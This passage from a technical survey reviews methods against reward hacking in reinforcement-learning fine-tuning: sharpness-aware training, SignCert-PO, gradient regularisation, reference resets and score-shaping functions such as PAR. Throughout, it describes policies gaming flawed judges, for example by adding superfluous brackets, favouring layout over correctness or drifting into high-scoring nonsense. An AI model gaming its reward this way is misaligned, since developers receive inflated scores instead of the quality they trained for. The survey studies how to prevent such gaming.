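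The algorithm treats $\delta$ and $\epsilon_\theta$ as constants in its last part. A step should take roughly twice the usual computation because of the second image. Kim and Sim tried 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for each radius and chose 0.01 for both.

### Results on image models

Kim and Sim first tested whether sharpness correlates with reward hacking. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older and fairly small image model, on HPSv2 and tracked HPSv2's sharpness. They used two other learned judges, PickScore and ImageReward, as proxies for true quality. Images in sharper regions tended to score worse on both, with correlations of −0.802 for PickScore and −0.669 for ImageReward.

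These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because the measurements come from successive stages of training. Any two quantities that rise or fall steadily during a run will correlate, whether or not one causes the other. Measuring different images from the same stage would be a better test.

They then added flattening to four existing training methods, which differ mainly in how many noise-removal steps the judge's gradient passes through. The table gives scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the test prompts that accompany HPSv2. Before this training, the model scored 23.57 on HPSv2 and 20.55 on PickScore.

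| Training method | HPSv2, plain | HPSv2, both changes | PickScore, plain | PickScore, image change only | PickScore, parameter change only | PickScore, both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | 26.87 | 28.28 | 20.67 | 20.82 | 20.78 | 20.91 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 | 32.02 | 20.35 | 21.22 | 21.43 | 21.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 35.81 | 21.96 | 22.01 | 22.01 | 22.13 |
| DRTune | 34.93 | 35.57 | 21.91 | 21.83 | 21.83 | 21.92 |

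Using both changes gave the best score in every row. With AlignProp, each change alone achieved most of the combined gain. Kim and Sim say that each change consistently improves all the metrics, but with DRTune, either change alone lowered PickScore. Combining them only brought it back to the level of plain training.

The full method also raised all three judges' scores on three larger image models, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, when they added it to ReFL and DRTune. Most of these gains were small. With DRTune on a set of test prompts called DrawBench, HPSv2 rose from 30.04 to 31.58 for SDXL and from 29.48 to 29.89 for Stable Diffusion 3. (The paper prints the second gain as 1.54, which is the SDXL figure copied into the wrong table.)

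The main results table incorrectly lists an ImageReward score of 1.452 for DRTune with flattening on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The text and the ablation both give 0.903. Plain DRTune scored 0.842, so the gain should be 0.061, but the table prints it as 0.61. Adding 0.61 to 0.842 gives 1.452, so the error probably came from a misplaced decimal point. The same column also prints a gain of 0.063 as 0.63.

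### Less hacking or better training?

In the table, only AlignProp shows the usual sign of reward hacking. Plain training raised its HPSv2 score from 23.57 to 25.12 while PickScore fell from 20.55 to 20.35. With the other three methods, plain training raised both scores, so there was little visible hacking to prevent.

Flattening also raised the HPSv2 score itself in every comparison. This fits better with flattening helping the policy to climb, perhaps by smoothing out small bumps that slow plain training, than with it keeping the policy off a narrow false peak. If plain training had climbed such a peak, it should have ended with the higher HPSv2 score.

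PickScore and ImageReward are also based on human preferences about images, so they would probably rise along with HPSv2 anyway. A straight line through the HPSv2 and PickScore results of plain DRaFT and plain ReFL gives a rough estimate of the PickScore to expect at each HPSv2 score. The flattened versions of DRaFT, AlignProp and ReFL all lie within 0.04 points of that line, and flattened DRTune lies 0.14 below it. Flattening therefore seems to have made little difference to PickScore at the same HPSv2 training score. A proper comparison would track both scores throughout each run.

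Flattening had mixed effects on the distance from the original model, which Kim and Sim measured by FID, a standard statistic for the difference between two sets of images. With ReFL, the distance fell from 76.4 to 48.7, even though the policy reached higher scores. With DRTune, it rose slightly, from 88.8 to 92.9.

Human ratings would be the best evidence against shared errors among the judges, but the human study reported in the conference version of *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* had only 17 participants. They preferred the flattened model's images in all four pairings of image model and training method, in 57 to 65% of comparisons for visual quality and 57 to 68% for match to the prompt. This consistency is encouraging, though Kim and Sim say the study is too small for definitive conclusions.

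### Why text is harder

Kim and Sim worked with images, so they could measure distance in pixels and follow a gradient to a worse neighbour. This is harder with text, because there are no intermediate points between one word and another. A 200-word answer with 50,000 possible words at each position has about 10 million neighbours that differ by a single word, and most of them are nonsense.

Counting edits is a poor measure of distance. "Take 2 tablets" and "Take 20 tablets" differ by one character, but if the correct dose is 2, a good judge should give them very different scores. Worst-case smoothing over single edits would give the correct dose the score of the dangerous one. This smoothing would penalise correct answers more as the judge got better at catching such errors.

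The neighbours of a text therefore have to be texts with nearly the same meaning, and a person or program has to decide which texts qualify. Jeung and colleagues had to filter out reworded robot goals whose meaning had changed. *PTEB* (2025), a method for testing models that turn text into numerical representations, prompts a language model to rate the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5. Ratings from 3.1 to 4.0 mean "very similar with minor differences", a description that could well fit the two doses. A neighbourhood built this way depends on a second learned model, whose errors add to the judge's.

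Text judges' scores can change sharply when an answer changes only slightly, which is the problem smoothing is meant to reduce. *reWordBench* (2025) found that changing only the format of answers to maths problems could cut a judge's ranking accuracy from above 95% to 73%. The paper also trains a judge to give paraphrases similar scores.

Average smoothing would be easy to add to language-model training, which needs only the judge's scores, not its gradient. A second model could rewrite each response eight times, and the policy's reward would be the average of the nine scores. The rewriter would probably drop the superfluous brackets that the policy of Ackermann and colleagues learned to add, so adding them would raise the reward much less. But it would also fix clumsy writing, and the policy would be rewarded for clarity that its own response lacked. With 256 responses per training step,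 the judge would have to score 2,304 texts instead of 256.

No published training run from 2025 or 2026 appears to average a text judge's scores over paraphrases of the response or variants of the grading prompt. The closest work, *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), deals only with grading. It scores the same answer under five similarly worded grading prompts and has a model predict whether a given prompt's score will agree with at least three of them. Averaging over the five prompts would avoid rewriting the response, but it would remove only false peaks that depend on the prompt's wording. If brackets raise the score under all five prompts, they also raise the average.

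### Perturbing the judge instead of the text

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid the problem of distance between texts by perturbing the judge. Randomised smoothing certifies how much an image can change before the classifier's answer changes. Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how much the judge's last layer can change before a response switches from above its group's average to below it, or the reverse. That switch determines whether training makes the response more or less likely.

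The method works on judges whose last layer multiplies an internal representation $h$ of the response by a list of weights to produce the score. If response $j$ differs from the group's average score by $A_j$, and its representation differs from the group's average representation $\bar h$ by $h_j - \bar h$, the smallest change in the weights that can cause the switch is

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}.$$

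Training then multiplies $A_j$ by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of the error the designers want to guard against. Suppose two responses both score 2 points above average, but the first one's representation is 4 units from the group's average and the second's is 20 units away. Their values of $\Delta$ are 0.5 and 0.1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the first response keeps 60% of its weight and counts as +1.2. The second counts as −2, so training makes it less likely even though the judge scored it above average. Ono and colleagues set $\epsilon$ so that it reverses the sign for a fixed share of each batch, which was 40% in one set of runs.

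SignCert-PO was tested with gold judges. On a summarisation task with Pythia 1B, a small open model, as the policy, the gold judge preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones 21% of the time after plain training and 60% after SignCert-PO. SignCert-PO's final gold score was also higher than the best score during plain training, so stopping the plain run early would not have matched it. With Qwen2.5 1.5B on the same task, however, SignCert-PO reached 66.0%, compared with 66.9% for plain training and 78.3% for a rival method. On general instructions with Qwen2.5 3B, it reached 50.8%, compared with 42.3% for plain training and 47.9% for the policy before training.

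The last layer is a small part of a judge, so Ono and colleagues checked whether $\Delta$ also predicts stability under other changes. They added noise to the numerical representations of the judge's input words, the nearest equivalent of noise on pixels. $\Delta$ had a correlation of 0.67 with how often a response stayed on the same side of the average. SignCert-PO therefore seems to capture some of the sharpness that smoothing over outputs would detect, without requiring paraphrases.

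The method still needs a KL penalty. When Ono and colleagues reduced the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.001, the gold score collapsed both with and without their method. The formula also doesn't apply to judges that write their grade as text, since they have no last layer that produces the score directly. The gains were largest when the judge was trained on only 116,000 comparisons, and they shrank as preference data increased.

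## Steering training towards flat regions

Designers can also leave every score unchanged and alter how the policy is trained. Ackermann and colleagues applied gradient regularisation to the reinforcement learning of language models. This method penalises how steeply the reward changes with the policy's parameters, which steers training towards flat regions of the landscape, where they argue that the judge makes fewer mistakes.

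Ideally, they would penalise the judge's Bradley-Terry loss on the responses that the policy currently writes. Measuring that loss would take new preference labels throughout training, so they penalise the squared length of the policy gradient instead:

$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2.$$

Here $J(\theta)$ is the average score of the policy's responses, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the penalty. The objective has no KL term.

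### The penalised update

To follow this objective, the algorithm has to know how the gradient itself changes. A full table of second derivatives for a policy with a billion parameters would have $10^{18}$ entries, but the penalty depends only on how the gradient changes along its own direction. Two gradients a short distance apart are enough to estimate that. Each training step has four parts:

1. The policy writes responses, the judge scores them, and the algorithm computes the gradient $g = \nabla_\theta J(\theta)$.
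2. The algorithm moves the parameters a short way downhill, to $\theta - \varepsilon g$.
3. It computes a second gradient $g'$ there, using the same responses and scores.
4. It restores the original parameters and updates them by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\left[\,g - \gamma\,\frac{g - g'}{\varepsilon}\right].$$

The learning rate is $\eta$, and $\gamma$ absorbs the factor of 2 that comes from differentiating a square. With $\gamma = 0.03$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the difference between the gradients is multiplied by 30. If the slope is 10 at the current parameters and 9.9 slightly downhill, the step shrinks from 10 to 7. In the maths experiments, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ were both 0.001, which reduces the update to $g'$ alone. This is almost the same as sharpness-aware minimisation, from which Kim and Sim took the parameter perturbation they used on image models. The only difference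 is that the downhill move grows with the gradient, whereas the move in sharpness-aware minimisation has a fixed length.

The penalty is zero at the top of every peak, however sharp, because the slope there is zero. Suppose the peaks from the previous section lie along a single parameter, and $\gamma$ is 0.01. Two widths from the top of the narrow false peak, the penalty reverses the step, and the policy moves away 2.25 times as fast as it would have climbed without the penalty. Two widths from the top of the true peak, the penalty shrinks the step by only 0.4%. But half a width from the top of the narrow peak, it makes the policy climb 6.3 times as fast. In this example, the penalty keeps a policy out of the narrow peak but does not free one that is already inside. Real training estimates the gradient from a batch of responses, and the average squared length of a noisy estimate stays above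 zero even at the top of a peak, so the penalty may still have some effect there.

Regularisation adds little computation if the second gradient reuses the responses generated for the first. In one set of maths runs on eight GPUs, it lengthened each step by about 1%. Writing the responses took 7.4 seconds per step, and the update took 60 milliseconds without regularisation and 150 milliseconds with it. The policy would write slightly different responses with the changed parameters, but writing new ones in a summarisation test almost doubled the running time and lowered the best win rate from 58.4% to 53.0%, with one run per setting.

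### From steepness to judge error

Ackermann and colleagues justify the penalty in three steps:

1. Penalising the gradient favours maxima that are flat in the policy's parameters.
2. At a flat maximum, the policy rarely writes two similar outputs with very different scores.
3. If true quality changes smoothly, two such outputs are evidence of judge error.

The claim about parameters rests on a standard inequality. If the gradient's norm is at most 2 throughout a neighbourhood, then moving the parameters by 0.1 within that neighbourhood changes the average score by at most 0.2.

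*Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Yoon, 2025) provides the link from parameters to outputs, in a study of policies for simulated movement. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal past two obstacles with a narrow gap between them. With standard training, the agent took the shortest path, close to the obstacles, where a slight error in movement could cause a collision. An agent trained with sharpness-aware minimisation stayed farther from the obstacles.

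Lee and Yoon's policies sample actions from a Gaussian distribution centered on an average action that the network computes. A small change in the parameters shifts this average, so if the parameter change doesn't reduce the reward, neither does the matching shift in the action. Their formula gives an upper limit on the shift that the policy tolerates, so even a policy that tolerates no shift would satisfy it. A guarantee has to use the direction in which the parameters move the action least. If a parameter change of 0.1 can shift the action by 0.3 in one direction but only 0.05 in another, the guarantee covers shifts of up to 0.05.

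Ackermann and colleagues extend this result to pairs of outputs. A violating pair consists of two outputs within a distance $\delta$ of each other whose scores differ by more than $K$. They first bound the slope of the judge's score at the policy's average output:

$$G = \frac{\hat L}{D} + \frac{\kappa D}{2} + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}\|Z\|.$$

Here $\hat L$ is the largest drop in average score when the output shifts by up to $D$, $Z$ is the random variation in the policy's outputs, and $\kappa$ is the fastest rate at which the judge's slope can change. A violating pair must then include at least one output further than $(K/\delta - G)/\kappa$ from the average, which is unlikely if that distance is large.

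A flatter maximum lowers only the term with $\hat L$. The others grow with $\kappa$, which is large for exactly the judges with narrow false peaks. For the peak of height 2 and width 0.05, $\kappa$ is 800. If the policy's outputs vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the last term alone is 64, but the steepest slope on the peak is 24, so the bound rules out only pairs that could not exist anyway.

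The step from violating pairs to judge error is on firmer ground. Suppose the true quality of two outputs differs by at most $L$ times the distance between them, and $P$ is the probability that two responses from the policy form a violating pair. The judge's loss then exceeds that of a perfect judge by at least

$$2\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 P.$$

If $K = 2$, $L\delta = 0.5$ and violations occur in 10% of pairs, people would choose the better output in those pairs at most 62% of the time, but the judge's scores imply at least 88%. The gap is 0.258, so the excess loss is at least $2 \times 0.258^2 \times 0.1$, or about 0.013. For comparison, the example pair about the blue sky had a loss of 0.37.

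This inequality gives only a lower bound on the error. Removing every violating pair lowers that bound to zero, but the actual error may stay high, because the learned reward can be wrong at a maximum even when the region around it is flat.

### How well the assumptions fit text

The theory covers a Gaussian policy with continuous outputs, but a language model chooses one word fragment after another, so its responses have no average to shift. The theory also requires a distance under which true quality changes smoothly, which is as hard to define here as it was for smoothing. Ackermann and colleagues concede that in maths, one could argue that only a single answer in a specific format deserves any reward, which would break the smoothness assumption completely.

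The update does not use any of these assumptions and runs on any language model. The theory gives a reason to try it, but experiments have to show whether it is worth using on text.

Whether hacked policies sit on sharper peaks is an empirical question. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies* doubts that reward hacking is generally more brittle than other strategies and suggests measuring the reward around hacked solutions. Ackermann and colleagues took related measurements while training a 1-billion-parameter policy to summarise. To measure sharpness, they tried 32 changes to the parameters at each saved checkpoint and recorded the largest drop in score. They also used a gold judge's labels to calculate the training judge's loss on the policy's current responses. The gradient, the sharpness and the judge's loss fell together. This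 agrees with the theory, though it is again a correlation over the course of training.

In a separate summarisation run, strong regularisation reduced the judge's loss below its value at the start of training. Neither a KL penalty nor the reference resets described below did this. This result is the closest test of the theory's central claim, but the theory concerns only the part of the loss that a perfect judge would avoid, and the total loss can also fall because the policy's responses have become easier to rank.

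The length of the gradient is a less useful sign of hacking. It rose when hacking began in one of Ackermann and colleagues' maths runs, but *SAGE* (2026) found that training without a KL penalty had consistently smaller gradients than training with one, along with higher training rewards and much worse final results. A policy that writes nearly the same response every time gets nearly equal scores within each group, so its gradient is small whether the response is good or bad.

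### Reference resets

With reference resets, the algorithm keeps the KL penalty but replaces its reference model with the current policy at regular intervals, every 200 steps in most of Ackermann and colleagues' runs. Earlier work used resets to stop the growing penalty from outweighing the reward.

If each stage of training reached its exact optimum, resets would amount to a weaker penalty. Each stage multiplies the policy's probabilities by another factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$, so after $k$ stages

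$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(k\,r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

which is the optimum for a fixed reference and a weight of $\beta/k$. Five stages at 0.3 should therefore match a single stage at 0.06. In an experiment with these weights, the proxy scores were indeed similar after about 1,200 steps, but the gold score was much higher with resets.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to implicit gradient regularisation, a known tendency of stochastic gradient descent to move towards flatter regions, mostly late in training. After each reset, the gradient grew sharply and the score rose quickly. The gradient shrank only once the score had levelled off, so longer stages gave training more time to reach flat regions. Longer stages also produced better policies, although 400 steps per stage took too much compute to use throughout.

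The experiments also tested the simpler explanation. No fixed penalty weight matched resets. Lowering the weight to $\beta/k$ on schedule while keeping the original reference improved on a fixed weight, but it did not match resets either. The paper attributes the advantage of resets over this schedule to resets holding the policy near the good region it found in the previous stage. That explanation does not require flatness, and the experiments do not separate it from the flatness explanation. An earlier version of the abstract, titled *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stated that resets implicitly use gradient regularisation. The later version states only that resets find flatter regions where the judge is more accurate.

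The main test used summaries of Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter gold judge labelled about 278,000 pairs for training the learned judge, then compared the policy's summaries with reference summaries. The table shows how often the gold judge preferred the policy's summaries.

| Policy | Before training | Fixed KL penalty | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
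| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets raised the score by 8 to 16 points on three policies but did not raise it on the fourth, which already had the highest score with a fixed penalty. The results table does not report the spread across seeds, but gains this large are unlikely to be noise alone.

That comparison does not include explicit gradient regularisation. In the tests of reusing responses, which used the same task and the same Pythia 1B policy, its best win rate was 58.4%, well below the 78.1% for resets and slightly below that of the fixed KL penalty. Those runs may have been shorter, but it remains unclear whether explicit regularisation is the better method for summarisation.

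### Instructions with a trained judge

The comparison of all the methods used AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, supplied the preferences for training the judge. It also decided how often the policy's responses beat the reference responses:

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
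| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The comparison was fair to the baselines, since every run used early stopping and the search covered at least as many weights for the KL penalty as for gradient regularisation. But only the 3B policy shows a large gain, and the differences for the two smaller policies are below 2 points.

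Ackermann and colleagues ran the entire procedure for the 1.5B policy three times independently, including the initial training and the judge. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty in all three runs, by 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 points. Reference resets beat gradient regularisation in the run with the most accurate judge, by 42.4% to 40.2%. Each method's results varied by at least 12 points between runs, so the judge used mattered far more than the choice of regularisation.

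GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences and evaluated the results, so the experiment works like a gold-judge test in which its judgments are treated as correct. The win rates would not reveal any errors that the learned judge picked up from GPT-4.1 Nano. Human ratings or an unrelated evaluator would have been a useful check.

### Maths with a program and with a prompted judge

Maths problems don't have this difficulty because a program can check the answers. Ackermann and colleagues trained policies on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with rewards from either a program that checked the answer or the prompted judge described at the start, Qwen2.5 1.5B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of test problems the policies answered correctly after training.

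| Regularisation | 0.5B, program | 1.5B, program | 0.5B, model judge | 1.5B, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| None | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

The 0.5B results are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of at most 3.8 points. The 1.5B results have no reported spread and probably come from single runs, so the collapse to 1.9% may not be typical.

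With the program as the reward, the policy cannot pass off wrong answers as correct, so gains from gradient regularisation reflect better training in general. Those gains were 4.1 and 2.8 points over no regularisation. With the model judge, they were 20.3 and 65.9 points, which is strong evidence that gradient regularisation prevented hacking in these runs.

Its advantage over the KL penalty is harder to attribute to less hacking. For the 0.5B policy, the advantage was 16.8 points with the model judge, but it was already 12.0 points with the program. Much of it probably arose because the KL penalty limited the policy's learning. Neither method's strength was tuned for maths, and the KL weight of 0.05 may have been too high. For the 1.5B policy, the advantage grew from 3.3 points with the program to 12.3 with the model judge, which fits better with protection against hacking.

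Unregularised training with the program still beat regularised training with the model judge, by 11.1 points for the smaller policy and 5.1 for the larger. A stronger judge also helped. Regularised training with the 1.5B judge reached about the same accuracy as unregularised training with a 4B judge, and took 84 minutes instead of 88.

The table also reports accuracy only at the end of training. Since accuracy peaked early without regularisation, a developer who could check the answers and stop in time would have lost less accuracy.

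Ackermann and colleagues also describe two problems with program-based rewards as reward hacking. On GSM8K, a response could earn up to 2 points for correctness and 3 for layout, and unregularised policies focused on layout at the expense of accuracy. On MATH, a harder set of problems, plain training raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy from 46.3% to 54.8%, while gradient regularisation raised it to 57.6%. Plain training improved all difficulty groups for the first 250 steps. By step 1,000, only the easiest group had improved further, and the hardest had fallen from 15.2% to 14.3%. With regularisation, the hardest group rose from 15.4% to 16.2%.

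These results show that the penalty can improve the distribution of effort during training. They are weaker evidence about false peaks, because the program still gave the correctness points to correct answers, and the problem on GSM8K came from how the designers weighted layout against correctness.

### Later tests

No independent group seems to have published a replication yet. Ono and colleagues, three of whom also worked on gradient regularisation, tested their own method on the same summarisation and instruction tasks, but the four baselines they name do not include gradient regularisation.

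*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026), the nearest later experiment, applied sharpness-aware minimisation to language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. A program checked the answers to maths problems, so the experiment did not test resistance to a flawed judge, but it did test whether the method reaches flatter regions. For a 1.5B policy, small random changes to the parameters raised the training loss by 0.44 on average after plain GRPO and by 0.06 after the flatness-seeking version. Adding the downhill move to an update lengthened the training step by only 0.4%.

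Kim and colleagues wanted to preserve variety in the policy's answers. With 256 attempts per problem, the share of problems that the 1.5B policy solved at least once rose from 64.8% to 67.3% over three seeds, though the confidence intervals overlap. Single-attempt accuracy fell from 15.6% to 15.2%. It fell further on programming problems, from 56.7% to 54.5%. These results make it less likely that flatness-seeking works by collapsing the policy onto a few similar responses, which would also shrink the gradient.

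Some evidence also suggests that a KL penalty can hold a policy back. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny network of about 100,000 parameters on single-digit multiplication, using a checker that accepted certain wrong answers. When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, training without a KL penalty suppressed these answers and reached 97.8% accuracy. A strong KL penalty removed the suppression and lowered accuracy to 82.1%. Li and colleagues describe this result as compatible with the findings on gradient regularisation, but they did not test that method.

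## Capping, bending and grouping the scores

Gradient regularisation leaves the judge's scores unchanged. Designers can instead pass each score through a fixed function before the policy trains on it. The function can cap high scores, bend the scale so that further gains count for less, or give nearby scores the same value. Designers don't have to retrain the judge, define a distance between texts or compute a second gradient.

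### Caps and curves

A cap replaces the score $r$ with $\min(r, c)$, so every output that scores above $c$ earns the same reward. This helps if the judge is reliable only below $c$. The designer has to find where each judge becomes unreliable, and a cap that is too low removes the reward for real improvement.

A common variant, clipping, limits each score to within one standard deviation of the running average. This removes the need to choose $c$, but the limits move as the policy's scores change. If the average score rises from 0 to 8 and the standard deviation stays at 1, the upper limit rises from 1 to 9, so the policy can still gradually climb a false peak.

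*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) derives a smooth curve from the probability that a response is good. It takes the logarithm of this probability as the quantity to maximise, which builds in diminishing returns. Raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 counts about six times as much as raising it from 0.9 to 0.99. A Bradley-Terry judge fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so the paper first subtracts the score of a reference response:

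$$r_{\text{LSC}} = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

The subtraction matters because the curve has steep and flat parts. Without it, if a judge added 20 to every score on a prompt, all the responses would land on the flat part, and the policy would learn almost nothing from that prompt.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, dropped the logarithm. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), compares the response with $M$ reference responses that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning:

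$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}^m)\big).$$

Each term is the Bradley-Terry probability, computed from the judge's scores, that the response beats one of the references. The reward is therefore the policy's expected win rate against an earlier version of itself.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A baseline response scores 0, the same as the reference. A good answer scores 2, and an exploit scores 8. The last column of the table shows the exploit's gain over the good answer divided by the good answer's gain over the baseline.

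| Function | Baseline | Good answer | Exploit | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Cap at 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Log-sigmoid | −0.69 | −0.13 | −0.0003 | 0.22 |
| Sigmoid | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.9997 | 0.31 |

Without a function applied to the score, moving from the good answer to the exploit raises the reward three times as much as moving from the baseline to the good answer. With a sigmoid, it raises the reward about a third as much. The log-sigmoid has a similar effect on high scores but no lower limit. A score of −8 becomes a reward of −8 with the log-sigmoid and 0.0003 with the sigmoid.

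### The exploit stays on top

The exploit still has the highest reward in every row. A strictly increasing function never changes the order of the outputs. If nothing else limits the policy, the best policy for a prompt produces only the top-scoring output. Bending the scores can therefore make a difference only where training involves a tradeoff between gains.

A KL penalty creates such a trade-off. In the exact solution given earlier, each response's probability under the reference model is multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model produces the exploit a thousand times less often than the good answer. The raw scores multiply the exploit's probability relative to the good answer by $e^{60}$, so the policy produces almost only the exploit. With the sigmoid, this factor is only 3.3, and the good answer remains about 300 times as likely as the exploit.

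The sigmoid also shrinks the whole scale, which has the same effect as a heavier KL penalty. The sigmoid makes the good answer 45 times more likely relative to the baseline. A KL penalty with a $\beta$ of about 0.53 would do the same on the raw scores, but the exploit would then gain a factor of about 90,000 over the good answer and end up about 90 times as likely. In this example, bending the scale therefore protects the policy far better than a heavier penalty that leaves the same incentive to write good answers.

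The protection depends on $\beta$, though. At 0.005, the value Fu and colleagues used, training to the exact optimum would raise the exploit's probability relative to the good answer by a factor of about 20 billion even with the sigmoid, so the policy would write the exploit. The sigmoid can still delay this, because its slope at a score of 8 is about 1/750 of its slope at 0, so training only weakly pushes the policy from one high-scoring output to another.

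Bending also matters when a designer adds up several rewards. Suppose one judge scores helpfulness and another scores safety. Response A scores 8 for helpfulness and −2 for safety, and response B scores 2 for both. The raw totals are 6 and 4, so A wins. If the designer applies a sigmoid to each score before adding, the totals are 1.12 and 1.76, so B wins. An extreme score from one judge can no longer make up for a poor score from the other.

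In the usual version of GRPO, which divides by the spread of scores in the group, a sigmoid helps with some groups but not others. If a group consists of the baseline, the good answer and the exploit, their weights on the raw scores are −0.98, −0.39 and +1.37, and training makes the good answer less likely. With the sigmoid, the weights are −1.38, +0.41 and +0.97, and training makes the good answer more likely. But suppose the policy already writes only exploits, and a group contains three versions that score 5, 5.5 and 6. The sigmoid reduces the gap between the highest and lowest scores from 1 to 0.004, but dividing by the spread enlarges it again. The weights are −1.31, +0.20 and +1.11, compared with −1.22, 0 and +1.22 on the raw scores. In GRPO without a KL penalty, a sigmoid therefore does little to stop a policy whose responses are all exploits from moving toward higher-scoring ones.

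### Preference As Reward

Fu and colleagues base PAR on two principles. The reward should have upper and lower limits, and it should grow quickly at first and then level off slowly.

The first principle comes from runs with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and uses its predictions as the baseline. In these runs, hacking began once the proxy score passed about 6. Lowering a fixed cap on the score reduced hacking, and so did raising the KL penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.1.

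For the second principle, they compared several curves. Curves centred on the reference score gave higher win rates than the same curves without centring. A policy's first responses score about as high as the references, so a centred sigmoid is steepest where training starts. A curve that started slowly and then levelled off abruptly gave lower win rates early in training and allowed hacking later.

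They also offer two theorems, both weaker than they look. The first is that if the reward at every step lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the total that the critic has to predict is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The experiments used a $\gamma$ of 1, which makes this limit infinite. The second is that if the feedback on a response is 1 with probability $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ and 0 otherwise, the probability itself gives the least noisy gradient of all rewards with the same average. This is a reason to use the probability rather than a random 1 or 0 drawn from it, but not a reason to prefer the sigmoid to the raw score or a cap, since these have different averages.

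The main experiment used Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, as the policy. The judge started from the same model and ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. The policy trained for one pass through about 33,000 prompts. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, compared the policy's responses on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark with those of the policy before reinforcement learning. The table gives the policy's length-adjusted win rate at the end of training and at the checkpoint that did best on a separate test set. Mean-and-spread scaling subtracts the running average and divides by the running standard deviation. Min-max scaling maps the range of scores seen so far onto 0 to 1.

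| Function | End of training | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipping to the running average ± one standard deviation | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Mean-and-spread scaling | 0.0% | 69.9% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

Plain training ended with the policy writing nonsense. When a user asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, its reply began "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads" and continued in the same style. Clipping was no better, possibly because its limits moved with the policy. PAR had the highest win rate at the end, but it led min-max scaling by 3.8 points, or 4.4 without the length adjustment. The abstract claims a lead of at least 5 points over competing approaches.

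The best checkpoints are nearly equal. PAR's final checkpoint scored higher than its "best" one, which suggests that differences of a point or two are noise. As Fu and colleagues acknowledge, PAR therefore did not produce a better policy than plain training stopped at the right time. But it made the timing matter much less, which is useful to a developer without a gold judge. When they trained for twice as long, PAR kept its win rate and min-max scaling did not. They still expect reward hacking in any run that lasts long enough.

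The strong result for min-max scaling makes it unclear how much the curve itself contributes. Min-max scaling is linear, so it cannot reduce the exploit's gain relative to the genuine gain. But it shrinks the scores, which makes the KL penalty relatively stronger. The main runs used a KL weight of only 0.005, and the table doesn't include plain training with a well-tuned KL penalty, so part of PAR's advantage over plain training may come from the smaller scale. PAR's better result over the longer run is the main evidence that the shape of the curve matters too.

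The log-sigmoid's weaker result is also puzzling, because both curves flatten at nearly the same rate for high scores. The difference may arise because Fu and colleagues centred the log-sigmoid on the 85th percentile of the reference scores, so it stays steep up to higher scores than a curve centred on a typical reference. Large negative rewards may also have made the critic's task harder.

Fu and colleagues then compared the judge's implied probability of beating the reference with the win rate that DeepSeek-V3 gave. The two agreed up to a probability of about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points over the reference. Beyond that, the win rate fell sharply. The sigmoid's slope at 0.8 is still 64% of its maximum, so the reward keeps rising well past the point where this judge becomes unreliable. A curve that levels off sooner might suit this judge better.

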